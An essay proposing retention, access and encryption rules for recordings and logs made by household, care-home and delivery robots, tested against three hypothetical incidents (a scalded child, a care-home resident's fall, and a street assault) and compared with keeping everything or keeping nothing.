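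This objection is decisive for ordinary footage. Nobody is likely to need a recording of an uneventful dinner. Keeping a sealed copy would create a risk with almost no benefit, so deleting it is better. The objection is much weaker for a short clip of an accident, because destroying the original could leave an injured person unable to prove what happened.

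## A proposed set of rules, tested on three robots

If a robot deletes uneventful footage and seals only short clips of accidents, somebody has to decide in advance what counts as an accident and how long to keep each record. The rules below are a proposal for making those decisions. No law or standard contains all of them, and better evidence could change many of the numbers.

### The rules

The robot keeps its logs for a long time but raw recordings only in a short rolling buffer. When a trigger saves a clip, the robot encrypts it and splits the key.

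In the table, "law" marks a number that a statute requires, "practice" marks one taken from an existing system, and "judgement" marks one based only on the arguments given here.

| Record | Default retention | What extends it | Who may open it | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings in the buffer | 60 seconds (practice) | A trigger, which also saves the next 60 seconds (judgement) | Nobody | No sound |
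| Raw recordings in saved clips | 90 days (practice) | A complaint or legal hold, reviewed every 60 days (practice) | Any two of three key holders together | Sealed original, plus a working copy with people masked |
| Derived data | 30 days (practice), or 90 days in care homes (judgement) | A complaint about that time and place | Care staff see alerts, and investigators see the rest | Only categories such as "person on floor", with no face templates or pose skeletons |
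| Decision log | 1 year, and 5 years for software changes (law for some robots, judgement for others) | A complaint or legal claim | The owner sees a summary. Injured people, investigators and repair engineers see the relevant entries | No pictures or voices |
| Session log | 3 years (judgement) | An investigation into misuse | Residents and auditors. Anyone recorded can ask when staff opened the recording | Only investigators and auditors see staff names |

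In a private home, the household, the manufacturer and an independent custodian each hold one share of the key. In a care home, the resident or a representative should hold one share, the care home another and the custodian the third. A delivery robot has no household, so an ombudsman who represents bystanders could hold a share alongside the delivery company and the custodian.

The triggers are unusual force, a fall, an emergency stop, a sensor or connection fault, and a button on the robot that anyone can press. The robot also saves video of risky tasks, such as carrying something hot or helping a person move, but deletes it within minutes if nothing goes wrong. The manufacturer may not train models on any of these records without separate consent from the people in them.

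### Where the numbers come from

The one-minute buffer matches the one on the Stockholm ticket inspectors' cameras. Chicago's police keep routine video for 90 days, as West Midlands Police do with video from custody areas. The 30-day period for derived data is close to the British police norm for video.

The retention periods for the decision log come from the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which may not cover home robots. Applying them to home robots is a judgement, based on the view that a child in a kitchen needs at least as much protection as a nurse in a hospital. The regulation reserves its compulsory records for national authorities, so a manufacturer would need a separate decision log, with its own legal basis, for injured people and engineers.

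Operator abuse can take a long time to surface, which is a reason to keep session logs for as long as three years. With the illustrative average delay of 180 days, the AI Act's six-month minimum would preserve the log in only 64% of cases, while three years would preserve it in more than 99%.

The buffer leaves out sound because a conversation usually reveals more private information than the accident it might explain. France's data-protection regulator takes a similar view of sound recording with surveillance cameras. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) reports that the regulator may accept separate audio recorders in limited cases, such as an assault, if a person switches them on by hand and they are not automatically linked to cameras. Operators may keep the sound only after an incident. A robot could follow the same rule with a separate button for sound.

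The proposal leaves out the three-day store of ordinary video considered earlier. If triggers catch 80% of accidents, dropping that store reduces the share with surviving video from about 85% to 80%. Losing video of one accident in 20 matters, but without the store, nobody keeps a whole day of anyone's home life on video.

### What published proposals recommend

Most published proposals for robot data set out principles and leave retention periods to manufacturers. CMS recommends a table of retention periods for each kind of data but doesn't suggest how long they should be. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoids, calls for each deployment to have stated retention and deletion policies. It would also let users inspect the robot's memory and require their explicit consent before anyone reuses that data. These are good rules, but a company could state a retention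 period of ten years and still comply.

Oak Forest Robotics (2026), an American company, published the Robotics Guardian Standard in July, with eight requirements for robots in private homes. Under the standard, a resident's private life belongs to that resident and not to whoever bought the robot, and nobody may turn the robot against a member of the household, including its owner. A manufacturer's rating is the lowest of its eight scores, so excellent encryption could not make up for poor protection of a flatmate. However, the announcement gives no retention periods, and the only signatory it names so far is Oak Forest itself.

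An international standard for humanoid robot data is also in development. Its proposed scope covers datasets from planning to decommissioning, including their security and privacy, according to MTA's *ISO/NP 26264-1*. But it covers data used to train and test AI models, so it may be of little help to someone who needs the record of an accident.

South Korea amended its privacy law in September 2023 to create a legal basis for robots, drones and self-driving cars to film identifiable people in public for business purposes. The regulator followed with a guideline of eight principles in October 2024, according to Yulchon's *PIPC Publishes New Guideline* (2024).

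Of these documents, only legislation sets fixed retention periods to compare with the table: six months, one year and five years, all for logs. The draft ethical black box by Winfield and colleagues makes retention depend on storage space. No published robot standard therefore supports or contradicts the 90 days for clips, which is a reason to treat that number as provisional.

### A child burned during a remote session

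Suppose a remote operator is using a home humanoid to make tea. A four-year-old runs round the kitchen counter into the robot's arm, and the tea scalds her hand. Her father holds her hand under the cold tap and presses the robot's button five minutes later. By then the buffer has overwritten the accident, but the video still exists because the robot started saving it when it picked up the hot mug.

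The clip, the decision log and the session log all survive. The session log shows that the operator was connected and that the parents had approved the session. The clip shows when the child came into view.

Investigators also need to know whether the operator or the robot's own software moved the arm. RCAN's *AI Decision Accountability at the Protocol Layer*, a proposal from an open robotics project, points out that the current safety standard for industrial robots does not require a record of which AI model issued a command. The decision log should therefore record the source of every command. If the operator ordered the arm to stop and it kept moving for another second, the fault is probably in the robot or its connection. If the log shows no stop command, the investigator has to find out whether the operator saw the child in time.

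The parents and the custodian can open the original clip without the manufacturer's agreement. The investigator hears the operator's account before showing them the clip. Repair engineers receive a copy that masks the child's face but leaves her hand and the mug visible.

The main loss is sound. A 1X employee operating NEO can hear as well as see through the robot, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. If the father shouted a warning and the operator ignored it, the silent clip might not prove that. One reason to save sound during remote sessions is that a stranger is already listening, but doing so would automatically link sound to the cameras, which the French regulator rejects for surveillance systems.

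The robot's records also don't show whether the operator's picture froze just before the child appeared, so the operator's workstation should log when each image arrived.

### A fall reported six weeks later

Suppose a care-home resident, Anna, has had a sore hip for weeks, and a scan reveals a fracture. She tells her daughter that she fell beside her bed one evening and that the robot drove past without helping. The daughter complains 42 days after the fall. A care home that kept all its video for 31 days would have deleted the recording 11 days earlier.

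If the robot detected a person on the floor, the fall trigger saved a clip, and the care home still has it. The decision log shows whether the robot sent an alert, whether the alert arrived and which account dismissed it. Staff who get many false alarms may start to dismiss them without looking. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend counting false alarms per day when evaluating care robots, and making clear which services a lost connection has delayed. Both would help an investigator work out whether the carer was careless or the alarm was badly designed.

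The fall is harder to investigate if the robot failed to recognise it, because the fall trigger would not have saved a clip. The derived data would still be available, because the retention period for care homes is 90 days. They might show that the robot was in Anna's doorway at 21:14 and include the entry "person seated, confidence 52%". RCAN's proposal argues that robots should treat a command differently when the model issuing it is 52% confident than when it is 95% confident. Here the low figure is a good reason to doubt the entry, but the investigator has no picture to check it against.

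The proposal therefore needs another trigger for care homes, one that saves a clip whenever the robot can't determine whether someone is on the floor. With this trigger, the robot would have saved a clip from Anna's doorway. It would also save more sealed clips of residents in their bedrooms. Carers should not be able to delete these clips after checking on the resident, because a carer who hadn't checked could destroy the evidence.

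Anna and the custodian can open any surviving clip even if the care home objects. If another resident appears in it, Anna gets a copy with that person masked.

Even with the new trigger, the robot might have been confident and wrong, or it might never have pointed a camera at Anna. The investigator would then have only the scan, the carers' notes and Anna's memory of an evening six weeks ago, and might never find out what happened.

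### An assault on the pavement

Suppose a delivery robot is waiting at a crossing when a man punches a stranger two metres away and runs off. Nothing touches the robot, so the buffer overwrites the video within about a minute. When police ask for the video the next day, the company can tell them only where the robot was and that it detected two people nearby.

The video survives if someone acts within that minute. The victim or a passer-by can press the button on the robot, and a remote operator who happens to see the attack can save the clip and call the emergency services. Police then need a warrant that states the time and place. The custodian checks that the clip matches the warrant before combining its share of the key with the company's. Police receive a copy that shows the attacker and the victim but masks everyone else.

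Part of this already resembles company policy. Serve Robotics promises to release robot video and audio only in response to valid legal process, and to take reasonable steps to notify the people affected when the law allows. This is stricter than its 2023 policy. But Serve decides how long to keep video using criteria such as the need to defend claims, so a pedestrian can't tell how long it will be kept.

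Police in San Francisco had a similar problem with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. A thief took a Waymo to a yoga studio, stole men's shorts, and left in the same car. According to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026), police did not serve a search warrant until April, months after the theft. By then, Waymo had deleted the video from inside the car. The outside cameras had blurred people's faces, and the thief's account did not lead to a suspect.

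Carscoops attributes the blurring to Waymo's own privacy practice, while Popular Science's *Police can't find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo* attributes it to privacy law. If the blurring is Waymo's own practice, the company can change it and keep a sealed original. Given the months of delay, even a 90-day period might not have saved the video.

Losing the video seems tolerable after a theft of shorts, but it is much harder to accept after a violent assault, when the victim could reasonably be angry that a robot with working cameras kept no footage. A manufacturer could add software that recognises violence and saves a clip, but every delivery robot would then be classifying pedestrians' behaviour, and it would save play fights and arguments as well as crimes. The proposal leaves this trigger out, even though some attackers will escape as a result.

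### Keeping everything under encryption

A rival approach is to keep all the video, encrypt it and split the keys. The best argument for this is that nobody knows in advance which minute will matter, and deletion, unlike storage, can't be undone. Keeping everything also helps people like Anna, whose robot may not have noticed anything worth saving. Supporters can argue that storing more video does little extra harm if nobody can open the archive without good reason.

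Engineers also have a reason to want a full record. Supervising a live robot takes so much attention that people miss things, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*. A complete log lets engineers study the robot's controls and decisions later, when they don't also have to keep it from falling.

With a 90-day period, this approach does better than the proposal on evidence in all three incidents, because it preserves the whole tea-making session, Anna's evening and the assault. It would be the right choice if evidence were the only concern.

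But recording everything stores far more video of people. A robot that films for eight hours a day would hold 720 hours of video after 90 days, compared with 15 hours if it saved five two-minute clips a day under the proposal. A thousand delivery robots recording everything would hold 720,000 hours of street video, and police could reasonably ask for some of it after any crime near a robot's route.

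Police and prosecutors already look for evidence in household devices. Fradella and colleagues describe an Arkansas case in which prosecutors charged James Bates with murder after a friend died in his hot tub, and sought recordings from his Amazon Echo speaker. The prosecutors may have had good reason to seek them, but a household that stores 90 days of video gives investigators much more to search.

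Encryption doesn't prevent such requests, and a software flaw could expose the video before the robot encrypts it. In the EU, keeping all household video would probably break the storage limitation principle. The approach makes more sense for a test fleet in the homes of adults who have agreed to it.

### Keeping nothing beyond operation

The opposite approach is for the robot to use its sensor data and then discard them, without keeping even a log. The best argument for this is that nobody can leak, steal or demand a recording that doesn't exist. Once the data are gone, the protection doesn't depend on the manufacturer being honest or on a custodian reading every warrant carefully. The EU's Data Act includes a right of access to data from connected products, but CMS notes that this right doesn't cover data a robot processes in temporary memory and immediately discards.

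People may also reveal more to a robot than they realise. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people told a robot more about their personal lives when they felt stressed or lonely. Axelsson and colleagues did not record their own workshops on wellbeing robots, so that the 22 participants could talk without feeling observed. A lonely person talking to a robot at home has at least as strong a claim to that privacy.

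A useful robot doesn't necessarily need continuous video. *Designing Robots for Families* (Xu, Michaelis and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot placed with eight families for four days to remind children about things such as homework and bedtime. The robot drove to a chosen place and took a snapshot. Software on a small local computer looked for people or objects, and sent the picture to an AI model in the cloud only if the scene required further interpretation. But the researchers evidently kept some of these snapshots, since the paper reproduces them, so a promise to keep nothing has to cover everyone who receives the data.

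Supporters can also point out that injured people may win compensation without recordings, because EU courts will sometimes presume a defect. This is a good argument about money, but engineers would still need to find out why the arm kept moving, because the same fault could burn another child.

| Incident | Proposed rules | Keep everything encrypted for 90 days | Keep nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
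| Burned child | Silent clip and full logs | Video of the whole session and full logs | Only the accounts of the family and the operator |
| Anna's fall | Logs and derived data, plus a clip if a trigger worked | Video, if a camera was pointing at her | Only the scan, the carers' notes and her memory |
| Street assault | A clip only if someone presses a button | Video | No video |

Keeping no records works worst after the burn, because the operator works for the company that may be at fault. Without a session log, the family might struggle even to prove that someone was steering the robot. Keeping no records will also be illegal for robots that the Machinery Regulation requires to keep logs.

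It could still suit some simple machines, such as a vacuum without arms or remote operators. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a similar arrangement for AI models, in which OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero data retention to approved customers. The paper acknowledges that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases, but suggests that strict eligibility rules could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. It also suggests keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious. By that reasoning, a robot that carries boiling water should keep its logs for longer than a robot vacuum.

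For homes and care homes, the proposed rules seem the best of the three approaches, because they keep most of the useful evidence while storing about 2% of the video. The choice is closer for delivery robots, where keeping only the compulsory logs would lose little except the clips people save by hand.

### If manufacturers set the triggers

A manufacturer that knows its robot has a weak grip could set the slip trigger so high that it almost never saves a clip. This is a serious objection because the proposal keeps no ordinary video as a backup. If triggers caught 50% of accidents instead of 80%, the other half would have no video.

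The manufacturer should therefore not choose the triggers alone. A standard could set a minimum list, and an independent laboratory could stage accidents with each model and publish the share that the triggers caught. Auditors could also use the decision logs. If a year of logs contains 300 slips but only ten clips, they can calculate, without opening any video, how many clips a lower threshold would have saved.

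*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes a separate monitor that checks a robot's behaviour and produces evidence for outsiders. The monitor would be too slow to stop an accident, so it would only record. The paper warns that if a monitor learns what is normal while the robot is still starting up, one of its checks can stop working while the record still looks fine. A trigger could fail in the same way, so the robot should test its triggers regularly and log the results. The paper reports no trial of the monitor, and its eleven requirements still need testing on real robots.

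### Rare failures across a fleet

Some faults are so rare that engineers may want video from every robot to find them. Suppose a grip fails once in 10,000 hours of use. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each work eight hours a day would have eight failures a day. If triggers caught 80% of them, engineers could request about six clips a day, which is plenty to study. A fleet of 100 robots would have a failure only every 12 or 13 days, so a small company would learn more from provoking the fault in a laboratory.

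Engineers can learn how common a fault is without pictures. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Privacy Notice* describes how the company's warehouse robots automatically report their serial numbers, hours of use, cases picked and number of faults, with no images or personal information. A household robot's report would need more care, since its hours of use can reveal when people are at home.

Training is a stronger reason to want video from the whole fleet. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that progress will depend partly on whether robots' physical experience can accumulate across machines, tasks and organisations. In January 2026, South Korea's privacy regulator announced plans to make it easier to use original video from self-driving cars and robots, according to Asia Business Daily. In May, a parliamentary committee passed an amendment that would let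 companies reuse lawfully collected personal data to develop AI, with the regulator's approval. Asia Business Daily's *How Will Personal Data Be Collected and Protected in Physical AI?* reports that Hyundai staff had complained that prior consent and original data were hard to get.

These are good reasons to collect training video, but not to take it from accident records. A company can pay willing households to contribute and explain to everyone in the home who will watch the video. Many robot service agreements make training rights a condition of deployment, according to Aii's *The Robot Is Not the Problem* (2026). A hospital that signs one gives away recordings of patients who never saw the contract. Regulator approval would be better than no check, but it wouldn't give those patients a choice.

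### Small companies and key custodians

A start-up with ten employees can't run a secure custodian, and shouldn't, because the custodian has to be independent. Several manufacturers could share one, as small websites share payment services. The custodian needs to store only its share of each key. If a robot saves five clips a day for 90 days, that comes to 450 shares of 32 bytes, or about 14 kilobytes. The clips would take up about 108 gigabytes per robot, which a small company can afford to store.

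Most of the custodian's cost would come from checking who is asking and why. A fee per robot could cover this, but the custodian would then depend on the manufacturers for its income, so its refusals and approvals need an outside audit. Splitting the key also protects households if a start-up fails. The household and the custodian can still open a clip without the company, as long as a copy survives elsewhere.

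Small companies could also share logging software. In *The accountability gap in ROS2*, a developer on the ROS forum announced an add-on that compares what a robot physically does with what its software commanded and records any differences in a machine-readable format. It requires no changes to the robot's navigation software. The project is early, and the developer was still asking for advice on the format, but it suggests that each company won't have to build a recorder from scratch.

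Manufacturers should remain responsible for work they outsource. The G7 DPA Roundtable (2026), a group of national data-protection regulators, wants manufacturers of connected home devices to ensure accountability when they share data with outside suppliers. A manufacturer should therefore answer for its choice of custodian, just as iRobot had to answer for the contractors who labelled its pictures.

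### Owners who want more recording

Some owners will want their robot to film all day, perhaps to catch a burglar or check on a nanny. They can fairly argue that it is their home and their robot, and that they could buy an ordinary security camera anyway. But a guest might never have agreed to come if they had known the robot was filming.

The robot could offer an "away" setting for owners who want security. It would save video only after the residents had confirmed that the house was empty, and would stop during a cleaner's scheduled visits. The robot would still record a burglar, without needing face recognition to tell guests from residents. A bright light and a sound that the owner can't turn off would warn anyone who arrived unexpectedly.

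When people are at home, the owner should not be able to lengthen the buffer or turn on continuous recording. This restricts what people can do with a robot they paid for, but the husband in Taiwan also had access to his own household's vacuum, and that did not make it acceptable to record his wife. Parents who want to check on a nanny can talk to the nanny about a fixed camera, which at least stays in one room.

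Guests also need a way to object. *Fostering Robots* (2025), a proposal for collecting data from robots in homes, recommends notices for visitors, a way to opt out of recording, and open logs of complaints. A guest could press a button to stop the robot from saving recordings during a visit. A safety trigger would have to override this, because a guest who has opted out could still be burned.
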